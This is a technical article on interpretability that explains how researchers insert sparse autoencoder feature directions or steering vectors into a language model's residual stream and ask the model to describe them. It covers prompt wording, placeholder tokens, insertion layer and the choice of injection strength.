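# Asking a language model to explain a sparse autoencoder feature or steering vector injected into it

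## Features, steering vectors and the idea of asking the model

Self-explanation is a technique for finding what a direction in a language model's internal state means. A researcher writes a question about the meaning of a word, replaces the model's internal representation of that word with the direction, and reads the model's answer. The technique dates from 2024 and is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers apply it mainly to sparse autoencoder features, which number in the thousands or millions and have no labels, and to steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

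### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector at each token position. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, this vector is the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for each entry in its vocabulary. Every layer then reads the stream and adds something to it. If $h^{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

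$$\hat h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \hat h^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

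*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it, so a researcher who overwrites the stream at one position changes what every later layer reads there. The stream has the same width throughout, so a vector taken from layer 12 can be inserted at layer 2, but whether it still means the same thing there has to be tested.

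The individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behavior. So researchers look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers.

### Sparse autoencoders and the two sides of a feature

Finding the right directions is hard, because models seem to use more of them than they have neurons or dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation: the model represents each concept with its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and the overlap causes little interference because few concepts are present at once.

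A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. The encoder gives each dictionary entry, or feature, an activation value:

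$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from those values:

$$\hat x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's learned weights for feature $i$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|,$$

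averaged over many tokens. The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on an average token fewer than 300 of them were active.

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector $w_i$, together with $b_i$, determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes when it is active. Some early SAEs forced the two vectors to match. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses tied weights, so the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix. Without that constraint, the two differ. A forum post by k uhlig quotes Anthropic's finding that the learned encoder weights are offset from the decoder weights, which keeps closely related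 features from activating one another. The post also quotes a replication by Neel Nanda, who found the two sets of weights "moderately different".

A feature's input and output sides can differ in meaning as well as in geometry. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mostly on sentences about business and financial competition and pushes the model's output towards war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature contributes the "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it.

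Self-explanation uses the decoder direction $d_i$. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, justify this choice by arguing that decoder vectors are directions in activation space, whereas encoder vectors serve the reconstruction task and may preserve meaning less faithfully. The encoder is a detector that the SAE applies from outside, and the model never uses its weights. A good description of $d_i$ therefore covers what the feature writes, but the common tests of a label check which texts activate the feature, and that depends on the encoder.

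### Steering vectors

A steering vector $v$ is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The standard recipe is a difference of means. One collects $N$ texts that show the wanted property and $M$ that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and subtracts the average activation at a chosen layer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, define it as the gap between two averages:

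$$v = \mu_P - \mu_Q, \qquad \mu_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in P} h(t), \qquad \mu_Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in Q} h(t).$$

Here $P$ is the set of texts with the property, $Q$ is the set without it, and $h(t)$ is the activation on text $t$. Their own experiments used 50 texts on each side. An older version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the pair with a dataset of contrasts. Other methods exist, such as using the weights of a linear classifier that separates the two sets, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still chose the difference of means because it was simpler and well supported.

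Unlike an SAE feature, a steering vector has a known origin, since its maker chose the texts, but the maker may still not know exactly what it means. Many of these datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, and if the wanted answer were always option A, the vector could encode the letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises the letters to prevent this. But if the positive texts also happen to be longer or more formal and nobody thought of that, $v$ partly encodes length or formality too.

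### Labels from examples

An SAE's training objective contains no words, so a feature leaves training as an index number. Feature 31,164,353 of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary became "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" only after people looked at the texts on which it was most active, which are nearly all mentions of the bridge. The usual remedy for the missing labels automates that reading. The literature often calls it "auto-interp"; the plainer name is example-based explanation. It has four steps:

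1. Run the model and the SAE over a large corpus, recording each feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. For each feature, rank the texts by how strongly it is active on them.
3. Show the top texts to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, and drew them from a wider range of activation strengths than the very top.
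4. Store the answer as the feature's label. Neuronpedia, a public website, holds large collections of such labels.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that their version costs 200 dollars per million features, so cost is a weaker objection to it than one might expect. Its dependence on texts is a bigger problem. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. This was partly because the passages were short. With passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% were never active.

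The selection of texts also shapes the label. The top examples tend to give a clear label that misses the feature's weaker activations, while examples spread evenly over the whole range can give a label too vague to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature, and that the method looks only at the input side, so it would find the business competition and miss the war. The method can't be applied directly to a steering vector, which has no encoder and therefore no activation value to rank texts by. One has to substitute something like the dot product of $v$ with each token's activation.

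### Putting the vector into a question

Researchers can also study a direction without any texts. The oldest shortcut is to multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token scores, then list the highest-scoring tokens. This takes little compute, but someone still has to interpret the list, and for vectors from early layers the list is often gibberish.

Early in 2024, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used models to describe internal states in sentences instead. Both started from the idea that a model that can write fluently about its input might also write about a piece of its own internal state if that state were part of the input.

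Chen and colleagues began with the observation that a chat model can summarise or repeat a passage in its prompt. They put a placeholder token where the passage would go. Then they ran the model on some other text, took the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ from layer $\ell$ at position $i$, and wrote it over the placeholder's vector at layer $k$ of the summarising prompt:

$$\bar h_{s}^{k} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell},$$

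where $s$ is the placeholder's position. From there the model generated text as usual, with no training of any kind. As a test they used descriptions of events in simple text-adventure games. After a sequence of actions, the hidden state at an object's name should carry the object's current condition, and the model had to pick the right condition out of two from that state alone. The method recovered 60 to 80% of this information, about as much as a linear classifier trained on 100 labelled examples.

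*Patchscopes* is more general and treats every such experiment as a choice of five things: the prompt that receives the vector, the position in it, the layer, the model (which may differ from the one that produced the vector) and a function $f$ that transforms the vector before it is injected. The token lists described above are a special case. In one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and had the model describe each one. The first descriptions were of Great Britain, later ones were of the Great Depression, and only after those did the model describe Alexander.

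Both papers warn that the layers after the insertion point keep computing, so they can add facts that were not in the vector. This also applies to all work that builds on these papers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector through that further computation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model answers "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may have contained the mountain but nothing about tourism, which the model may have added because it is a likely continuation of "Mount Everest".

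*Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, August 2024) applied the procedure to SAEs. It kept the placeholder and the question but replaced the hidden state with $\alpha d_i$, a decoder direction $d_i$ multiplied by a number $\alpha$. This required no corpus and no second, larger model. Most later work on the method, including that of Pepper and colleagues, starts from this version.

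A decoder direction is a much less natural vector to insert than a hidden state. The model computed the hidden state while reading real text, and its later layers handle similar vectors on every token. The model never produces a decoder direction alone. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a typical activation is the sum of many features, often a couple of hundred, plus a constant and a remainder that the SAE fails to capture (up to 35% of the variance). A single term from that sum is unlike anything the later layers received in training. *Self-explaining SAE features* calls the inserted vector "just an arbitrary vector of the same dimension". A steering vector is no more natural, since it is a difference between two averages.

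It is not obvious, then, that the method should work. The best argument for it is a hypothesis from Chen and colleagues. They suggest that layers come to share a code because they all add to the same residual stream, so a vector from one layer stays readable at another.

The experimenter has to decide where to inject the vector, whether it replaces the placeholder's activation or adds to it, and how to word the surrounding question. The experimenter also has to choose the vector's length, because a direction, unlike a hidden state, doesn't come with one. The answer then has to be checked against something other than how plausible it sounds. Pepper and colleagues stress that most vectors have only a narrow range of workable lengths, and that outside it the model still produces confident, well-formed definitions unrelated to the vector. For some directions, such as a feature for a spelling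 pattern, the answer should be discarded however it scores, because there is no meaning for a definition to capture.

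## How to insert a direction and put the question

Self-explanation needs a model that the researcher can run and interrupt, because the insertion happens partway through the computation. A public chat interface gives no access to that point. The code is short:

```
d = decoder direction of the feature
d = d / length(d)

text  = question containing the placeholder
        + first words of the answer, up to an open quotation mark
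slots = positions of the placeholder among the tokens of text

for each strength a in a list of strengths:
    several times:
        run the model on text, and at layer k set
            residual_stream[slots] = a * d
        let the model continue until it closes the quotation mark
        save a and the answer
```

The steps for a steering vector are the same except for the first line. Dividing each vector by its length makes strengths comparable across features, and Pepper and colleagues scale all their vectors to length one for this reason. The placeholder should be a single token. Tokenisers often join a letter to the space or quotation mark before it, so the safest way to find the placeholder's position is to print the tokens.

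Chen and colleagues overwrite the placeholder on every pass through the model. One overwrite is enough with most generation software, which processes the prompt once and stores what later tokens will need from it. Later tokens can't change the placeholder's vector because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Code that keeps overwriting during generation can change the new tokens' vectors by mistake.

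A control run is also cheap. Chen and colleagues take the finished answer and compare the probability of each of its tokens with and without the insertion:

$$\mathrm{relevance}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token, and $h$ is the inserted vector. In the Mount Everest answer, the tokens in the name should score high and the tokens about tourism should score low. A high score shows only that the token depends on the vector, which can also be true of a token in a wrong answer.

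Researchers have made different choices at almost every step. Nguyen, a reader of *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried variations on its method, judged the answers by eye and described the work in the comments. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to describe inserted features and compared several ways of inserting them.

| Source | Model | Question | Where the vector goes | Layer | Operation |
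|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | Summarise the message | Five copies of a placeholder | 3 | Replace |
| *Self-explaining SAE features* | Gemma 2B | Meaning of the word "X" | The letter X | 2 | Replace |
| Nguyen | Gemma 2B | The placeholder and a question mark | The unknown-text token | 2, then earlier | Replace |
| Pepper and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and others | Meaning of the placeholder | A reserved token | 0 (embedding) | Replace |
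| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | Complete "The target concept is:" | Last four tokens of the prompt | 16 | Add |

### The wording of the question

*Self-explaining SAE features* uses the prompt *What is the meaning of the word "X"?* and begins the model's answer with *The meaning of the word "X" is "*, leaving the model to continue from the open quotation mark. Without this opening, a chat model might ask what the user means or explain that X is the 24th letter of the alphabet. Because the model only has to supply a definition, the first token it generates should already depend on the vector, which makes the probabilities at that point worth examining. The closing quotation mark gives a natural place to stop generating.

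The question assumes that the direction stands for something a dictionary could define. This is reasonable for a feature that responds to one noun, but it fits poorly when a feature is active on the second of two names or on an opening bracket in a formula. The model will produce a definition anyway. Other prompts make other assumptions. Chen and colleagues ask for a summary, which treats the vector as a message. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest "Tell me facts about X", which suits a person or a place, and "The capital of X is", which suits only a country or region. Pepper and colleagues keep the 2024 question but drop the phrase "the word", which seems the better default because it assumes a little less. They also use no system message. This works well with their Llama models, but they note that some other models may expect one.

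It is uncertain how much the wording matters without training. When Nguyen replaced "word" with "concept" or "number", the answers changed slightly at higher strengths. Nguyen suspected that the surrounding words were mixing with the vector and cut the question down to the placeholder and a question mark. That alone did not fix the answers at high strengths. Nguyen judged them more consistent, on four features, only after also changing the placeholder. Adding back single words such as "Explain" or "means" made the answers worse at high strengths.

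Meng and colleagues found that the wording of the question had almost no effect. They tried five wordings and used a second language model to judge how often the model's description agreed with the feature's existing label. On one test set of 1,000 features, agreement ranged from 52.2% to 53.7%. But they fine-tuned the model separately for each wording, so it could learn how to answer each one. For a model without this training, Nguyen's few examples are more relevant, though still weak evidence.

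Nguyen's most successful prompt was a hybrid that included five to ten of the texts on which the feature is most active, with the active word in each replaced by the placeholder. For two features that the plain question handled badly, the model then gave the right word at every strength from 10 to 100. This consistency is suspicious because the method is usually so sensitive to strength. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and Nguyen reports no run of this prompt without an injected vector. The hybrid also requires the example texts that self-explanation was supposed to make unnecessary. It may still be a good way to get a label, but it is weak evidence about what the direction means by itself.

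### The placeholder

The choice of placeholder matters even when the vector replaces the placeholder's activation, because the layers before the insertion process the original token. If a researcher replaces the activation of a letter X at layer 2, attention in the earlier layers has already carried information about the X to the tokens after it, and that information remains there after the replacement.

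Nguyen found that at high strengths the answers drifted towards letters and characters even with the shortened question, as if it had been about the letter X. The model may have been unable to interpret the vector and answered from what remained of the X. Nguyen then replaced the X with the token that Gemma's vocabulary reserves for unrecognized text. On a feature for words with a particular beginning, about 80% of the answers then contained that beginning. That figure is rough, because the printed comparison covers only one feature, with three answers at each of two strengths. None of Gemma's other special tokens seemed to work better.

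Pepper and colleagues use a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that the model's makers left unused. They chose it to prevent leakage, but pointed out that their set-up didn't need it. They insert the direction at the embedding layer, before any later layer has processed the placeholder, so there is nothing to leak. A neutral token is useful when inserting at any later layer, and it has no downside.

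Every copy of the placeholder needs the vector. The 2024 prompt contains X twice, once in the question and once in the start of the answer, and *Self-explaining SAE features* replaces the residual stream with the vector at both positions. If a researcher replaces only the first, the start of the answer still refers to the letter X.

### The layer

*Self-explaining SAE features* takes features from layers 6 and 12 and inserts them at layer 2, and it reports that layer 0 or the input embedding works as well. One can instead insert each direction at the layer it came from. The layers after that one already process activations containing the direction, and one doesn't have to assume that it keeps its meaning at other layers.

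Inserting a vector late can make it harder for the model to explain, because few layers remain to process it. In those layers, the model has to connect the vector with the question, carry the result to the position where the answer begins and turn it into words. Gemma 2B has 18 layers, so inserting a layer 12 feature at its own layer leaves five. Results from Meng and colleagues fit this explanation. They inserted features at their own layers in Gemma 3 27B. With equal amounts of training, agreement with the existing labels was 48% at layer 16, about 40% at layers 31 and 40, and 25% at layer 53. However, each layer had its own SAE, and later features may simply be harder to describe.

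Nguyen found that inserting the direction at an earlier layer made the answers clearer and more direct for three features, but was wary of relying on a layer other than the feature's own.

A direction from the middle of a model may be readable at an early layer because layers encode information in similar ways. This hypothesis has some support. Chen and colleagues inserted every hidden state at layer 3, and the descriptions got better as the source layer got later. If vectors became less readable with distance from their own layer, we would expect the descriptions to get worse. But later hidden states also contain more of the information that the test asked about, so the result doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

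Pepper and colleagues ran a larger test on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, inserting each at the embedding layer. They had the model write texts based on its own descriptions and checked whether the feature was active on them. Without any training, this succeeded for 41% of features, though the count was lenient because a feature passed if any of four insertion strengths worked. They then trained a small transformation of the vector, once for each layer and once for all layers together. The shared version succeeded for 65.7% of features and the layer-specific versions for 64.7%, although the shared version had no information about which layer a vector came from. This surprised them, and they offer two explanations. The geometry of the residual stream may stay much the same from layer to layer, or most of the benefit may come from a constant that the transformation adds to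 every vector, which would help the model describe vectors from any source. The second explanation can't account for the 41% success rate without training, because no constant was added in that test.

For simple word features in Gemma, another reason is that the model uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn the last layer's vector into token scores at the output. A direction that raises the output score of "phone" therefore points partly towards the input vector for "phone", and inserting it at the bottom of the model is a little like typing the word. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables and many features don't correspond to a single word.

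Without training, the embedding layer is the best place to try first, because every layer of the model can then process the vector and the leakage problem does not arise. If the answers are poor, the next few layers are worth trying.

### Replacing or adding

Replacement sets the activation at the placeholder's position $s$ to the vector alone:

$$h_s \leftarrow \alpha\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction at length one and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. Addition keeps what was there:

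$$h_s \leftarrow h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat d.$$

The factor $\bar n$ is the average norm of the activations at the chosen positions, so $\alpha$ gives the strength of the insertion as a fraction of that norm.

A good argument for addition is that it puts the feature back into a sum, whereas replacement leaves only the direction. But the placeholder's own content stays in the activation at whatever layer one adds the vector, so the model has to describe a mixture. When one inserts the vector early and asks about the meaning of a word, replacement is easier to interpret because there is nothing else at that position to describe.

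There is little direct evidence on how best to insert the vector. Meng and colleagues compared addition with a blend that scales the old activation by $1-\alpha$ and adds the new vector. At strengths from 0.1 to 0.3, the two differed by at most about two points on their largest test sets, with a single training run for each. Even at 0.3 the blend keeps 70% of the old activation, so the comparison doesn't test full replacement. They also ran the original Gemma 3 27B, without their additional training, using the same prompt and addition at layer 16. Its descriptions agreed with the existing labels for only 1 to 3% of features. This test used one answer per feature at one strength, whereas the main run in *Self-explaining SAE features* generated 32 answers per feature to choose from. Still, a set-up copied from a trained system will probably work poorly on a model without that training.

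The number of positions seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues repeat the placeholder five times. Replying to a reader of *Self-explaining SAE features*, a co-author recalled that three copies had not improved the definitions much, and Nguyen saw no benefit from 10 to 50. Meng and colleagues use no placeholder and add the vector to the last four tokens of the prompt, which open the model's turn. Spreading it over more of the prompt made little difference to their trained model. Without such training, a vector added where the answer begins directly affects the first word, as in ordinary steering, so the model may output a word that the direction promotes without describing anything. A placeholder inside the question at least makes the model process the vector before it answers.

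You can inject more than one direction at once. Nguyen averaged a feature for France with a feature for capital cities, and the model's answers referred to Paris, or sometimes to other towns. This is a useful check on the set-up, because neither feature alone should produce the answer Paris.

### Asking for the word itself

A definition doesn't explain some features well. If a feature is active on one particular token or on words with a certain spelling, the model may define one of those words, and the reader can't infer the pattern from that definition. *Self-explaining SAE features* therefore adds a second prompt. It contains an instruction to repeat "X" four times exactly as written, followed by the start of the answer, a numbered list with the first three entries filled in. The vector replaces every X, as before, and the model completes the fourth entry.

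An earlier prompt of this kind, from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, lists random tokens, each with an arrow to a copy of itself, and ends with the placeholder. They used it to estimate from a middle layer which token the model would eventually predict. In every model they tried, it did better from layer 10 upwards than methods that convert the vector directly into token scores. The repeated pattern encourages copying, so the model has less opportunity to add facts of its own.

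Another advantage of the repeat prompt is that its failures are easy to recognise. When it fails, the model usually outputs a blank or the word "repeat", copied from the instruction, at most strengths, and unrelated tokens at the rest. A failed definition is harder to spot because it looks like any other definition. However, the repeat prompt usually produces only one token, and inserting three vectors in a row to get a longer string did not work well. It also doesn't help when the model isn't picking up the vector. The measure that *Self-explaining SAE features* uses to detect this often looks much the same for both prompts.

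The second prompt needs only a few tokens of output, so it makes sense to run both on every feature. If the repeated token and the definition agree, the feature probably concerns that word. If the token stays the same but the definition keeps changing from one word to another, that suggests a spelling pattern. If the definition stays the same but there is no repeated token, the feature may represent a concept that no single word covers. If both prompts fail, the definitions should be discarded, even if they look sensible.

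### One feature from start to finish

*Self-explaining SAE features* runs both prompts on feature 2086 in a layer-12 SAE for Gemma 2B, a simple example that it calls the "phone" feature. This feature is a good first test because Neuronpedia already has an example-based label for it, in which GPT-3.5 describes phone-related terms such as "phone calls" and "phone number". The feature is active on 0.06% of tokens.

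1. Load the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and the matching SAE, which has 16,384 features and reads the residual stream after layer 12. The match needs checking. When Nguyen tried the post's feature for opposites, the answers were about the People's Republic of China, and Nguyen suspected a wrong model.
2. Take decoder direction 2086 and multiply it by the model's output matrix. The top tokens should be "phone", "Phone", "phones" and, a little lower, "telephone", as on Neuronpedia. If they aren't, the index or the matrix is wrong, and there is no point in going on.
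3. Scale the direction to length one. Write the question about the word "X" with its begun answer, and find both positions of the X.
4. Replace the residual stream at those positions, at layer 2 to follow the post or at the embedding layer to avoid leakage. Generate a few answers at each of a range of strengths. The post's main run used 32 strengths between 0 and 200.
5. Do the same with the repeat prompt.

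If the set-up works, there should be a range of strengths at which the model defines a device for talking to people at a distance and answers the repeat prompt with "phone" or a close variant. Below that range its answers are likely to contradict one another, and above it they tend to become empty, such as "a word used to refer to something". If the model doesn't describe or name a telephone at any strength, the code is more likely at fault than the feature.

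There is no such check for an unlabelled feature. Pepper and colleagues give three answers obtained without training for a feature that responds to event-handling code, the part of a program that runs when something happens. They chose the example to highlight their trained version, so these answers are worse than average. At strength 1 the model described "a small hill or mound of earth", at 2 a system that detects an event and reports it, and at 3 a formal meeting. Only the second is close, though all three are equally fluent.

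## Choosing the injection strength

The model's explanation depends heavily on the length of the injected vector. *Self-explaining SAE features* found that in Gemma 2B, a vector that is too short leads to contradictory definitions, and one that is too long leads to definitions general enough to fit almost anything. The range of lengths that works differs from feature to feature.

Both kinds of failure produce fluent answers, so readers can't detect them from the wording. Pepper and colleagues tested the three definitions of the event-handling feature produced without training: the mound of earth at strength 1, the detection system at strength 2 and the formal meeting at strength 3. The model wrote short texts to match each definition, and 0%, 17% and 3% of them, respectively, activated the feature.

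*Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, a forum post from October 2024, reports the same difficulty with a similar method. Some features needed a larger strength before the definitions became relevant, and the post's author could not explain why.

### What the length changes inside the model

Part of the explanation follows from the architecture. It is a derivation, and the experiments described below fit it without testing it directly.

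In Llama and Gemma models, the attention step and the MLP don't read the residual stream itself. Each reads a copy that the model has first rescaled to a standard size, a step called normalisation:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Here $D$ is the width of the stream, $g$ is a list of learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with $\alpha\hat d$, the strength cancels:

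$$\mathrm{norm}(\alpha \hat d) = g \odot \sqrt{D}\,\hat d.$$

When the injected vector replaces the original activation, normalization rescales it to a standard size, so the first attention step after the insertion reads the same vector whether the strength is 5 or 500. *Self-explaining SAE features* suggests that low strengths fail because the signal is too weak for the model to detect. With replacement, that can't be literally true at this first step unless the vector is very short. Normalization adds a small constant before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero, and this leaves very short vectors below the standard size. With a constant of $10^{-5}$ and a width of 4,096, a vector of length 0.1 arrives at 44% of the standard size and a vector of length 1 at 98%.

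The strength starts to matter once the model has added something to the stream. Each attention step and each MLP writes a vector $u_j$ back at the placeholder's position, so after $m$ additions the stream there is

$$h_s = \alpha \hat d + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_m.$$

Because every component works from a normalised copy, the additions don't grow in proportion to $\alpha$. A short injected vector soon becomes a minor part of the sum, while a long one dominates it. If the additions together have length $U$ and lie at right angles to $\hat d$, they turn the vector by an angle $\theta$ with

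$$\tan\theta = U/\alpha.$$

If $U$ is 20, the vector turns by 76 degrees at strength 5, 27 degrees at strength 40 and 6 degrees at strength 200.

This plausibly explains both failures. At low strength, the later layers receive mostly what the earlier layers added. Those additions depend on the direction, but also on the surrounding question and on how the early layers process an unfamiliar input, so a small change in strength can produce a different mixture and a different definition. At high strength, every later layer receives almost the bare direction, because normalisation shrinks the early layers' additions to almost nothing. Later layers use those additions when processing an ordinary word. Without them, they may have little to go on except that the question concerns a word, though this is a guess.

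The derivation also predicts that the answers will eventually stop changing as the strength rises, because every reading approaches $\mathrm{norm}(\hat d)$. The angle depends on the ratio of $U$ to $\alpha$, so raising the strength from 5 to 10 matters far more than raising it from 100 to 105. The strengths tried in a search should therefore be spaced by a constant ratio.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses ordinary steering, where one adds a vector to change what the model writes. It proves for a simplified language model that the probability of most tokens rises with the strength, peaks and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, so at intermediate strengths the model favours the concept's tokens and still spreads its probability over more than a few of them. The proof unrealistically assumes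 that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that a context contains only one concept, but experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

In that theory, the peaks also move with the context. For self-explanation the context is the question, so a strength that works with one wording may not work with another. Nguyen saw a similar effect in Gemma 2B, where answers to longer prompts became slightly clearer when the vector had two to five times the norm. The theory explains the failures less well. It predicts that the tokens most closely tied to the concept take over at extreme strengths, but self-explanation at high strength produces definitions with no particular concept in them.

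### Strength relative to the local activation

An injection strength that works at one layer of one model may not work at another layer or in another model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that residual stream length varies considerably with depth and between model families, so the same strength can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering verb tense and aspect, found that values from 5 to 25 were enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, well below what the other model it tested needed, and that the workable value grew with depth as the activations grew. Pepper and colleagues, who learn the strength as part of their trained method, started the search at 5 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and at 30 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

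Early layers also tolerate less injection strength. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a strength of 1 was enough at the early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong injection severely damaged the text's coherence at early layers but not at late ones. These figures come from steering the answer itself, so they don't carry over to a placeholder in a question, but most self-explanation takes place at those same early layers.

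The usual remedy is norm-matched addition, the form of addition introduced earlier, in which the strength is a fraction $a$ of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

What the next layer reads then depends only on the angle between $h'$ and $v$. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, which is roughly true of two unrelated directions in a space this large, the new vector has length $\|h\|\sqrt{1+a^2}$, and its component along $v$ is $a\|h\|$. Dividing one by the other gives

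$$\cos(h', v) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

The cosine between the new activation and $v$ is 0.01 at $a = 0.01$, 0.196 at $a = 0.2$ and 0.707 at $a = 1$, so the injection turns the activation towards $v$ by about 0.6, 11 and 45 degrees. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a cosine of 1, which addition approaches only at very large $a$. At $a = 0.2$, only 4% of the new activation's squared length lies along $v$, which may partly explain why the untrained Gemma 3 27B matched the existing labels for no more than 3% of features at that strength.

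The effect of a given value of $a$ also depends on the formula. Meng and colleagues tested a blend that multiplies the old activation by $1-a$, so $a = 0.3$ gives a cosine of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for plain addition.

Researchers don't agree on which length to use as the reference. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to describe features, uses the length of the activation at the placeholder and sets $a = 1$. Meng and colleagues average over the positions that receive the vector. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which injects vectors into whole sentences and asks the model which sentence was altered, uses one typical length for the entire layer. The typical length is more stable when activation lengths vary a lot between tokens, and it is the only sensible choice for replacement, which removes the placeholder's own activation.

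When the injected vector replaces the original activation, the derivation above implies that its strength matters relative to what the later layers add, which does not depend directly on the length of the discarded activation. The typical length of the residual stream is still a reasonable stand-in, since the stream is the sum of such additions. In a 2024 comment on *Self-explaining SAE features*, a reader asked whether the best strength matches the average length of the other tokens' vectors, but nobody there reported a test. Until someone tests this, it is still worth searching over strengths, with the typical length as a starting point.

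*Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* inserted vectors as token embeddings in Gemma 2B and chose a strength that put them where a real token's embedding might be. The embeddings lie about 3.8 from their average, so the default vector is the average embedding plus 3.8 times the feature's direction. The post got no useful results without the average embedding, although using the feature's direction alone did work in *Self-explaining SAE features*, with a different prompt. The 3.8 is measured before Gemma scales its embeddings. Gemma models multiply each embedding by the square root of the stream's width before the first layer, a factor of about 45 for Gemma 2B, so a length of 3.8 in the embedding table becomes roughly 170 in the stream.

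### Measures for choosing a strength automatically

Reading the answers at every strength is feasible for ten features but not for ten thousand. *Self-explaining SAE features* therefore looked for quantities computable during generation that would indicate the best strength.

The first quantity is self-similarity. If the model has picked up the vector, information about it should have reached the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Self-similarity is the cosine between the residual stream at that token, taken at layer 16 of Gemma 2B's 18, and the original feature direction:

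$$S(\alpha) = \cos\!\big(h^{16}_{\mathrm{last}}(\alpha),\, d\big).$$

Self-similarity is better for identifying features that are hard to explain by this method than for choosing a strength. It keeps rising after the definitions have turned generic, so it peaks above the best strength. But when even the maximum is low, the feature is usually hard to explain. According to the post, explanations generally succeed above about 0.01, but typical values differ between layers, so each layer needs its own threshold.

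A feature's self-similarity doesn't always match how well the prompts explain it. One feature, which the authors read as pointing from a first item to a second, has low self-similarity, although the definition prompt and the repeat prompt each recover part of its meaning. Another feature, connected with "Sara" and "trace", has high self-similarity, but both prompts fail on it.

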